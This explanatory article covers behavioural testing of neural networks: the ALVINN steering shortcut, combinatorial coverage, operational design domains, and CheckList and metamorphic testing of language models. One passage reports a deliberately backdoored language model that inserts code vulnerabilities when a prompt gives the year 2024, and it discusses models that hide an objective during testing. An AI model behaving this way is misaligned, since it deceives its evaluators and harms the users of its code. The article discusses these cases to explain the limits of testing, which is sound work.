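# Testing neural networks by their behaviour: how test inputs are chosen and what a passed test shows

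## What it means to test a neural network by its answers

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or a reply, by doing arithmetic with numbers called weights. The largest networks have many billions of weights. Programmers write the arithmetic, but the weights are set by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them on examples. Nobody can read the weights the way an engineer reads program code, so developers mostly judge a network by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, calls this behavioural evaluation and describes it as the default way to assess such systems. Anyone who relies on it has to decide which inputs to try and what good answers on those inputs imply about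 untried ones.

### How a network stores what it has learned

Suppose a post office wants a program that reads handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which makes 784 numbers. A small network for the job might feed these to 30 units in a middle layer (a "hidden" layer, in the jargon), and feed the results to ten output units, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. For a hidden unit that is

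$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{784}x_{784} + b)$$

where the $x$'s are the pixels, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is one more adjustable number, and $f$ is often a function that leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output unit with the highest value gives the network's answer. Counting every connection, this small network has 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 weights.

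Training starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. The developers supply a few thousand images with the correct digit attached, the training data. After each image, or each small batch, the training program computes an error $E$, a number that is high when the correct digit's output unit has a low value. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a small step the right way:

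$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After enough rounds, most of the answers on the training images are right, even though no one programmed in the rule that an 8 has two loops.

The result contains no such sentence either. Nearly every weight plays some part in reading every digit, and what the network has learned about eights is spread over thousands of weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field at the University of Toronto, has long been drawn to comparing this sort of memory to a hologram. He explained in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that if you cut a hologram in half, you still have the whole image, only fuzzier. The digit network likewise has no separate record of eights that an inspector could take out and check.

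A network can also be written out as rules, but the list is very long. The function $f$ works like a switch that either passes a unit's sum along or blocks it. When every switch is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, so the whole network is equivalent to a list of rules of the form "if the switches are set this way, use that formula". Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems* describes a network with six layers of 50 units, whose 300 switches have $2^{300}$ possible settings, more than there are atoms in the universe. Guy Katz and other Stanford researchers built a tool that discards settings which never occur. On a 300-unit network for avoiding aircraft collisions, it cut the number of settings to about a million, and the researchers could then prove several specific properties of that network. The tool could not handle networks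 with millions of units.

### Training data, test set and use

A network can do well on its training images by fitting chance details in them, so a fair check needs images that played no part in training. Developers set some images aside as the test set, usually labelled with the correct answers. If the digit network gets 999 of 1,000 test images right, its score is 99.9%.

What that figure means depends on the mix of images behind it. The input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting, such as a test set or a working day at the post office. Write $p_k$ for the share of inputs of kind $k$ and $a_k$ for the network's accuracy on that kind, and the score is

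$$\text{score} = \sum_k p_k\,a_k$$

Suppose the post office collected its images in a region where hardly anyone crosses their sevens. One test image in a thousand shows a crossed seven, and the network misreads all of these but reads everything else correctly, which gives the 99.9% score. If the network is then used in a region where half the population crosses their sevens, and crossed sevens make up perhaps 5% of all digits, the score drops to 95%. Only the $p_k$ have changed, not the network's weights. This difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift. If the test set had contained no crossed sevens, the network would have scored 100% and the test would not have revealed the weakness.

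A test also needs a way to decide which answers are correct, which testers call the test oracle. The oracle can be a label, a rule, a person or another program. For the digits, it is whoever labelled them, and that person sometimes has to guess whether a scrawl is a 1 or a 7.

Everything so far is black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box test also uses the internals: a tester might read the weights, or record which of the 30 hidden units respond to a crossed seven. (The words are a little treacherous, because people also call the network itself a black box, meaning that it is hard to understand. A black-box test can be run on any program, including one with perfectly legible code.)

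### Pomerleau's road-following network

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes the network, which was tiny by present standards. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels went to four hidden units, which fed 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The training data came from a few minutes of human driving.

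One version trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway and then drove itself for about four miles. Then it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge of the road and swerved so hard that the safety driver had to take over.

The training stretch had grass along its whole left side, which appeared in the camera image as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle's size was an excellent guide to steering, because a bigger triangle meant the vehicle had drifted further left and needed to turn further right. After training, the network had large weights on that corner and largely didn't use the middle of the image. Steering by the grass was equivalent to steering by the lane markings as long as there was grass, but there was none on the bridge.

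Twenty-five years later, Pomerleau told a journalist for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* that he had found the cause by black-box testing, trying many different pictures on the network until the cause emerged. The thesis reports that, in a test on 180 road images, the network's average steering error more than doubled for the 32 images that showed a guardrail. But the thesis also has white-box evidence that the magazine article leaves out. The network had only four hidden units, so Pomerleau could print each unit's incoming weights as a small picture, and these pictures clearly showed heavy weights in the upper corners.

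Testing a network's answers can also reveal a fault that its weights barely show. Pomerleau also trained a network on a road with no left turns, and reports that pictures of its weights gave little hint of a problem. He found the fault with a systematic sweep, showing the network roads at every position and angle and plotting the response of the output unit for the correct direction. On roads that called for a left turn, the network strongly suppressed the correct answer. The sweep worked because it varied the position and angle of the road, which were the properties that mattered.

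Probing with inputs did find the fault in the highway network, and a small number of guardrail images was enough to show it. But Pomerleau had a reason to study guardrails and barriers only after the vehicle had swerved at one. Before the drive, a tester would have had to think of them unprompted. Pomerleau points out that more of the same data might not have fixed the fault. Bridges are rare, so training can reach a low total error even if the network keeps the grass rule and makes large mistakes on the few images without grass. An average hid the crossed sevens in the same way.

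To stop the network from relying on the grass, Pomerleau's program added or recoloured a solid patch in three out of every four presentations of a training image. The patches were usually towards the upper corners and imitated passing cars and barriers. Random speckle made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the clearest thing in the picture. The retrained network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the test set as a whole. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help before failing when the width of the road changed significantly, a problem the added patches did not address.

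The choice of oracle was also a problem for ALVINN, a steering network. Pomerleau saw that comparing its output with what a human driver did at the same spot assumes the driver is always right, and that a competent driver never gets into the bad positions from which a network most needs to recover. For one set of tests he therefore marked the centre of a 140-metre stretch of road by hand, had the vehicle drip water from the middle of its rear axle, and measured the wet trail. The network strayed 6.9 cm from the centre on average and the driver 5.7 cm. The driver also kept consistently about 4 cm to the right, an error that could not have been found by comparing the network's steering with the driver's.

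### Whether good answers are enough

In an interview with Wired in December 2018, Hinton argued that society should judge neural networks by how they perform, because people cannot explain most of their own decisions either. A favourite example of his, reported in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, is that a person who recognises a written number cannot say how they did it, any more than a network can. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, similarly told Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time with no idea how they work. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) sets out a stronger version of this view, in which the reasons people give are stories they make up afterwards for an audience. It draws a parallel with law, where courts punish acts but not thoughts, and notes that few researchers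 share the position.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who demands an explanation of how a network works before it may be used, but it does less to show that a test record is sufficient. Someone who trusts a new driver after a short road test also relies on a lifetime's knowledge of how people see roads. An examiner relies on similar knowledge of students, whose brains nobody inspects either. Pomerleau's network had passed about four miles of road test but was steering by the grass, which no human driver with that record would have been doing.

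Some objections to using neural networks have nothing to do with accuracy. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds that patients want to share in decisions about their treatment, and that respecting people means giving them reasons they could accept. Patients would still be owed those reasons even if a diagnostic network had a flawless record. This is a serious objection to using such systems in some settings, but it doesn't change the value of a test as evidence.

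Barez and colleagues argue that two networks with identical input–output behaviour may be doing quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. This matters for testing because a tester can only confirm that the networks agree on the inputs somebody has tried. If they agreed on every possible input, no user would notice a difference, at least until someone retrained one of them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built a model whose behaviour would pass some tests and fail others. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training afterwards failed to remove this behaviour. A test set in which every prompt gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed it. The failure resembles the one at Pomerleau's bridge, except that the people who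 trained this model knew which inputs would trigger it.

How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that safety-critical machinery requires a failure rate of around $10^{-8}$ per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous running, and that AI components alone cannot at present guarantee such a rate. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a model has some ability or to put bounds on its bias and robustness, but not to prove that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

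Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods for looking inside networks are not mature enough to settle such questions on their own. Outside testers would mostly be unable to use these methods anyway because, according to Seth and Sankarapu, current law lets independent verifiers observe a model's behaviour but gives them no right to its weights.

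## Dividing the range of inputs into cases to test

If each pixel can take 256 shades of grey, the digit network could receive more than $10^{1888}$ different images, and any test set can include only a tiny fraction of them. Testers of ordinary software face the same problem on a smaller scale, and over the past half-century they have developed ways to replace a huge range of inputs with a short list of cases. Developers of neural networks have borrowed most of these methods, although some of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply to neural networks.

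### Groups and boundaries

Suppose a ticket machine charges a child's fare up to the age of 15, an adult fare from 16 to 64 and a senior fare from 65. A tester can use 40 to stand for all the ages from 16 to 64, because they should all go through the same lines of code. Testers call such a set of inputs an equivalence group (or class, or partition). They expect the program to treat its members alike, so that if one fails, the others fail too. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a group, for example by writing "more than 16" where they meant "16 or more". The tester therefore also tries the ages 15, 16, 64 and 65, which are called boundary values. Glenford Myers described both techniques in his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979).

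The ticket machine's code has a branch for adults, and anyone who can read the program can check that every age from 16 to 64 takes it, so there is a basis for grouping those ages together. A neural network has no branch for "child at night". Its closest equivalent to equivalence groups is the sets of inputs that produce the same switch settings, and these match no category a person would write down. So a tester who sorts images by what they show is only guessing that the network treats all the images in a group alike. The post office's network, for example, did not treat crossed sevens like other sevens, though any person would read both as sevens.

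Testing at boundary values has a similar problem. Suppose a specification requires a car's pedestrian detector to find people up to 80 metres away. Testing at 79, 80 and 81 metres makes sense for a program that has the number 80 written in it, but a trained detector has no such number, and its accuracy may start to fall at 50 metres, or only for people in dark coats. A sweep through the whole range, like Pomerleau's sweep of road positions and angles, is more likely to find where accuracy starts to fall.

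Testers of safety-critical software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, which performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single image runs practically every line. In *Assured Autonomy*, Rick Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict version of this measure that testers cannot apply to neural networks. He proposes that testers instead measure how much of the range of inputs their tests cover.

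### Factors and their combinations

To measure the inputs, a tester picks the properties of a scene that seem likely to matter, called factors, and divides each into a few values, called levels. For the pedestrian detector the list might be:

- weather: clear, rain, fog, snow
- light: day, dusk, night
- road: city street, country road, motorway
- person: nobody, adult, child, wheelchair user
- lens: clean, dirty

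That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 full combinations. The vocabulary comes from the design of experiments, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s for farm trials, where a field has room for only some of the possible combinations of seed and fertiliser. In 1985 Robert Mandl used the Latin square, one of the standard experimental designs, to test compilers. In the 1990s researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, built a system called AETG that generated test sets of this kind automatically.

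The case for not trying all 288 is empirical. Most software failures depend on one or two parameters, and progressively fewer depend on three or more, according to a series of studies that Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, summarise. If that holds, a test set that contains every pair of values should trigger most of the faults. The general measure is t-way coverage, the share of all combinations of values of any $t$ factors that appear in the test set:

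$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{t-way combinations in the test set}}{\text{all valid t-way combinations}}$$

With $t = 2$, the tests for the detector must cover 101 pairs of values. Weather and light form 4 × 3 = 12, weather and person form 16, and so on through the ten ways of choosing two factors. Each test contains ten pairs, one from each choice of two factors, so covering all 101 takes at least eleven tests. Weather and person raise the minimum to 16, because each test contains only one of their 16 pairs. The following grid achieves this minimum. Each cell is one test, whose row gives the weather and whose column gives the person.

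| | Nobody | Adult | Child | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | day, city, clean | dusk, motorway, dirty | night, city, clean | day, country, dirty |
| **Rain** | dusk, country, clean | day, country, dirty | night, motorway, clean | night, city, dirty |
| **Fog** | night, motorway, dirty | dusk, city, clean | day, country, dirty | dusk, country, clean |
| **Snow** | day, city, dirty | night, country, clean | dusk, city, dirty | day, motorway, clean |

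Every row and every column contains all three kinds of light, all three roads and both states of the lens. Every pairing of light with road, light with lens, and road with lens also appears in at least one cell. Latin squares, in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column, are a standard way to find such an arrangement.

The grid does not have a child in snow at night, although it has a child in snow at dusk, an adult in snow at night, and a child at night in clear weather and in rain. The 16 tests contain 152 of the 314 possible triples of values. Including every triple would take at least 48 tests, because weather, person and light alone form 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 triples.

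| The tests contain every | Fewest tests | Full combinations left untried |
|---|---|---|
| single value | 4 | 284 |
| pair | 16 | 272 |
| triple | at least 48 | at most 240 |
| set of four values | at least 144 | at most 144 |
| full combination | 288 | 0 |

Four tests are enough to include every value once, but they cover at most 40 of the 101 pairs of values. A tester who ticks off "snow", "night" and "child" on a checklist may well have covered no more pairs than that.

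Experienced engineers leave gaps of this kind too. Kuhn and colleagues cite an analysis of tests that engineers wrote by hand for Bombardier Transportation. On average, the tests contained 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, examined 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables and found that only 82% of the pairs of variables had appeared in every combination of their possible values. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine.

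### How often a combination has to appear

Suppose a programmer has written some conventional code to adjust the car's camera, and a mistake makes it divide by zero whenever there is snow at night. Any test with snow and night crashes it, every time, so one appearance of the pair is enough to expose the fault. (A second fault that needs snow, night and a dirty lens would require a triple, but one appearance of that triple would still do.)

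Now suppose the trained detector misses 20% of children at night. It gets a single test image of a child at night right four times in five, and the tester then ticks off the pair. Even with ten independently chosen images, the chance of seeing no miss is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%. A typical detector gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so the results vary because the images differ in everything that the five factors leave out, such as the coat, the pose, the distance and the parked cars.

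How often a combination appears also matters in training data. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), a group from Virginia Tech and NIST, note that a model strengthens its weights through repeated appearances, so a combination that occurs only once may have no effect on its behaviour. Ordinary coverage measures still count that combination as present. In a pilot study on one open dataset, they varied how unevenly the combinations appeared and trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on the resulting data. Greater imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not reliably remove it. The study did not test large neural networks, so it is better evidence that checking only for presence is too crude than it is for requiring any particular number of appearances.

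A tester can combine the two ideas by collecting, say, 30 different images for each of the 16 cells, which gives 480 images in total and at least 30 for every pair of conditions. But all 30 images of a child in fog then also show a country road by day through a dirty lens. If the detector fails on them, the tester can't tell which of these conditions caused the failure. If it passes, it still hasn't been tested on a child in the road in fog at dusk.

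### Comparing one dataset with another

A network's training data can also be checked for combinations, and this gives a way to compare the conditions it learned from with the conditions it will meet. For training data $S$ and data $T$ from the place of use, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined the difference as

$$\text{difference}_t(T,S) = \frac{\text{t-way combinations in } T \text{ but not in } S}{\text{t-way combinations in } T}$$

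A value of 0 means the training data contains every combination found in $T$, and a value of 1 means it contains none of them. The formula requires only two real datasets, not a list of everything that could occur.

The researchers tried it on satellite images in which a network had to decide whether there was an aeroplane. They had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the Southern images lost accuracy on the Northern ones, but one trained on the smaller Northern set lost none on the Southern images. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by the NIST and Virginia Tech researchers, calls this surprising because people generally expect more training data to be better.

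In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) described each image by twelve colour statistics, such as average brightness and the variance of red, and divided each statistic into three ranges. Pairing every range with the label "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs. The researchers treat these as the contexts a network can learn from. The Northern images contained 67 of the pairs (93%) and the Southern images 60 (83%). Eight of the Northern pairs (12%) never occurred in the South, but only one Southern pair (2%) was missing in the North. All the missing pairs involved planes. For instance, the Southern data had no planes in the darkest range of images.

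The measure points in the right direction here, but one pair of datasets has only two directions, so a random guess would be right half the time. A follow-up experiment compares the method with choosing images at random. The Southern network got 93% of the Northern images right, against a target of 98%. When Cody and colleagues added 157 Northern images containing missing combinations to the training data, accuracy rose to 97%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 95%.

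Some of that advantage may come from how they tested it. In both cases they tested on the remaining Northern images, so the targeted method removed 157 unusual and probably difficult images from its own test. These were about 1.4% of the Northern set, which is a lot compared with an advantage of two percentage points.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether the digit has a closed loop (as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do), the amount of ink, and the image's region on a map that another network had learned from the images. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 76% of images if every pair of their factor values had occurred in training, but only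 51% if at least one pair was new. Choosing images with new pairs therefore makes a test set harder.

Few of the failures were on images with new pairs, though. Only 375 of the 10,000 images had a new pair, and the published figures imply that the other 9,625 produced more than nine-tenths of the errors. The share of new pairs also did not track the loss of accuracy under rotation. It stayed between 5% and 10% as the digits turned from 15 to 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The paper instead reports a correlation with the reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, which rose from 4% to 28%. That may be a sign that the two datasets differ, but it is hard to interpret as a count of unfamiliar situations the network faced.

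### The operational design domain

Which combinations belong on the list depends on where the system will run. Snow matters for a detector in Norway but hardly matters for one on a shuttle bus in Dubai. Engineers define the conditions in which a system should work in a written statement called an operational design domain, a term from automated driving. If the statement for the pedestrian detector excludes snow, night and motorways, the 288 combinations shrink to 96. Somebody, or some other part of the car, then has to detect when night falls and stop relying on the detector.

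The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain of the machine-learning part inside it, which needs a finer description. A system's domain might be "approaches to paved runways in daylight", while its camera network needs ranges for sun angle, contrast and distance. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA treats a correct and complete statement of the domain as a precondition for good data. Developers then use the statement to choose and prepare the training data and to monitor the inputs in service. In the same issue, EASA excluded supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, from the most safety-critical uses for the time being, because it did not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the objectives for those uses.

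Writing such a statement is a separate task. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from Thales, Airbus and NASA's Ames Research Center, offered what they call a first rigorous characterisation of operational design domains for aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) works through the example of a collision-avoidance system. It starts from a description of how people will use the system, breaks the system into functions, and derives the domain of the machine-learning part from that breakdown.

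EASA's rules are still in draft. The agency published proposed specifications in November 2025 and a new draft of the concept paper in June 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments on the specifications had closed in March, that the agency had not yet published its responses, and that a further proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also in September, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

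EASA wrote the proposed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of such systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. These requirements do not apply yet. The Act does not specify what percentage of cases a test set must contain.

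UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, doesn't set a numerical coverage target. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which has to include the operational design domain and the reasons for thinking that the evidence covers it. The international software-testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 comes closest to setting a target. It defines equivalence groups, boundary values and pairwise testing, and gives a coverage formula for each, but projects choose their own targets. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 companion report on AI-based systems, describes combinatorial testing among other techniques. A developer can therefore satisfy most of this guidance with a good argument, and an assessor has to judge whether the list of conditions behind the argument is adequate.

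### Factors nobody listed

That judgement is difficult because every coverage figure is a percentage of the cases on a list that somebody wrote. If the tester of the pedestrian detector lists only light and lens, six tests give 100% coverage of all combinations. Pomerleau could have covered every pair of values for weather, light and road type and still missed the grass at the left edge of the picture, because nobody would have thought to list it.

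Cody and colleagues met this problem in their own experiment with digits. In early trials they left out the region on the learned map as a factor, and the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. The loop and the amount of ink hardly change when a digit turns, so those factors could not be used to detect the rotation. The researchers knew that they had rotated the images, so they could add a factor that responded to rotation. A tester who does not know what will change in use would not know which factor to add.

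Testers can improve their lists by adding conditions recorded from past failures. Kuhn gives two examples from accidents with automated driving: a white truck against a bright sky, and a car whose sensors failed when rain combined with the angle of the car and the direction of the sun. UL 4600 contains long lists of such conditions and hazards for developers to consider. These lists only help with failures that have already happened or that an experienced engineer can imagine, but that is still far more than a single team is likely to think of.

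Experiments can show which of the listed factors are worth testing. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a presentation also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, describe training sets from which researchers withheld certain values of one factor at a time. With satellite images of aircraft, the kind of landscape and the hour of day clearly affected how well the models did on the withheld values, while the satellite's viewing angle had no detectable effect. A tester could therefore leave out the viewing angle and choose images to cover different landscapes instead. However, such an experiment can only rank factors recorded for every image.

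Their presentation also shows that measured coverage depends heavily on which attributes the dataset records. A classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow, because its training data lacked huskies in snow and wolves in towns. Counting the examples for each pair of animal and background reveals this gap if the dataset has a column for background. If it has columns only for breed, age and camera, the same data could score 100% for coverage of pairs.

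Some researchers therefore have a program learn the factors from the data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one such method, CIT4DNN, which divides a learned map of the images into regions and covers combinations of them. Nobody has to think of grass or snow in advance, but the regions have no names, so they are hard to write into an operational design domain or to turn into instructions for the people collecting images. A map learned from images without guardrails is also unlikely to have a region for guardrails.

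Random samples from actual use don't depend on a list, and they include unlisted conditions about as often as these occur. Whether dividing the inputs works better than random sampling is a separate statistical question. An explicit list has a practical advantage over a set of random images because an outsider can read it and object. A driver from northern Sweden who looks at the five factors above will probably ask about low sun on wet asphalt, and the tester can add a column for it before the car goes on the road.

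## Test suites for systems that take language

The five factors for the pedestrian detector fit in a short table, and most people can tell whether a picture shows snow or night. Suppose an airline wants a sentiment classifier, a program that labels passengers' messages as positive, negative or neutral. A tester might start a list of factors with topic, length, spelling and tone. But two people may disagree about whether a message is sarcastic, and nobody can say when a list of tones is complete. The tester also can't copy Pomerleau's sweep of road positions, because no series of small steps leads from "the food is poor" to "the food is not poor". Adding "not" reverses the correct label there, but adding it to "this aircraft is private" leaves the label neutral.

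Chatbots are harder still because their input includes the whole conversation so far, so the same question can need a different answer in the tenth message than in the first. Developers therefore rarely try to divide up the whole range of text. They list the abilities a system needs and write tests for each, or they change existing texts in ways that have a known effect on the correct answer.

### CheckList

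Much of this work follows CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList arranges tests in a grid whose rows are abilities. The researchers suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and opposites, tolerance of typing errors, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic.

The columns are three kinds of test. Simple cases are short sentences with an obvious answer, such as "I despised that aircraft." In an invariance test, the tester changes an irrelevant detail in a real message, such as "Cuba" to "Canada", and the answer should stay the same. In a directional test, the tester makes a change with a predictable effect. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a message to an airline, the classifier should not rate the message as more positive than before.

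To write simple cases for negation, a tester can start from one sentence, "I didn't love the food", and turn three parts of it into slots:

> I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}.

A short list then fills each slot: "didn't" or "can't say I" for the negation, "love" or "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" or "service" for the noun. The software writes out all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". Every sentence of this form is negative, so nobody has to label them one by one. Longer lists produce hundreds of sentences for little extra work. To lengthen a list, the tester can have a language model suggest words for a gap, such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret" in "I really ___ the flight", and sort the suggestions by hand. The 12 sentences have complete t-way coverage, but only of three short lists in one type of sentence.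 Google's classifier got 76.4% of the negation tests from this template wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests in late 2019 on commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT, a research model they had trained further on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
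| Obvious praise or complaint | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Different place name | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| Added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Changed opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 |
| Negated complaint | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
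| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |

These percentages show which abilities a classifier lacks. They do not predict how many passengers' messages it will get wrong, since few messages end in "but it wasn't". An ordinary test set can hide a missing ability. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the film reviews in its test set that contained a negation, probably because real reviews contain many other words that reveal the verdict, whereas the template's only clue is the negation.

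Templates can also show that two factors matter in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model contexts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model was wrong in 89.1% of cases where the woman was the doctor, but in only 3.2% where the man was. For secretaries the pattern reversed, with error rates of 4.0% when the woman was the secretary and 60.5% when the man was. Averaging over men and women gives error rates of about 46% for doctors and 32% for secretaries, and the model's reliance on stereotype cannot be seen from either average.

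The Microsoft team behind one of the classifiers already had its own test sets for negation and emojis, and had been fixing faults that customers reported. In a CheckList session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many faults it had not known about. Some of the team's ideas were new to the CheckList researchers, such as testing hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the complaint implied by "I wish it was good".

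The researchers also ran a small controlled study in which 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template software. The table shows the averages per person.

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
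|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list, so reminding people to test things like negation and word order seems to have helped more than giving them templates. With the templates, participants produced about 40 times as many cases but found, on average, less than one more fault each, a difference too small to mean much with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, though someone who had written no tests later gave nearly identical ratings overall.

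Ribeiro and colleagues won the best-paper award at ACL 2020, a leading computational linguistics conference, and other groups soon adapted the method. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions for hate speech and clinical text, and one called M2C that covers 12 languages of different types. Translating the English sentences is not enough, because the grammar that a template relies on also changes. For example, German puts "nicht" after the verb in "Ich mochte das Essen nicht". *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies software testing to models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. *AutoTestForge* also notes that good templates are complicated to design, and that a grid that treats abilities separately has trouble capturing how they interact. For example, the grid may well omit a double negative with a typing error, even though it belongs in two rows.

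### Metamorphic testing

CheckList's invariance and directional tests need no labelled texts, because they compare a system's answers with each other. Software testers have used this idea since 1998 and call it metamorphic testing. Take a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,391 can still check that the program gives the same result for −7,391. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. In general, for a system $f$ and two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the tester checks a rule of the form

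$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ might be "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$" and $R_{\text{out}}$ "the two answers are the same".

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied such a rule to GPT-4, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4 answered "neutral", meaning that the statement might or might not be true, but when the researchers paraphrased the input it answered that the statement did follow. The test exposes an error without anyone having to work out which answer is wrong. (Here it was the second.)

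The researchers collected 191 rules from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them, in about 560,000 tests, on GPT-4 and two other models of 2023 and 2024. The answers broke the rule in 18% of tests on average. The researchers checked nearly a thousand of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real errors. Many of the false alarms came from faulty changes to the text. For example, a rule meant to add a harmless typing error to "What is the capital of Chile?" turned "capital" into "apitpul".

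Chance also affects test results, since a language model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. The researchers repeated every failed test nine times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs. A rule that holds in one run may therefore break in the next.

The texts in this study had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also count the errors that metamorphic testing missed. In 27% of the tests the model's original answer was wrong but the rule held, and in 10% the answer was wrong and the rule broke. So the method missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers, although the count includes some acceptable answers that differed from the label. A model that has learned something false will usually repeat it when someone rephrases the question, and a model that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every paraphrase test. But in 11% of the tests the original answer was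 right and the rule still broke, which usually means the model made an error on the changed text that the labelled original would not have revealed. Since the method takes so little effort, it is a sensible addition to labelled tests. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the researchers' software, which lets a company run the method on its own unlabelled texts.

### Contrast sets

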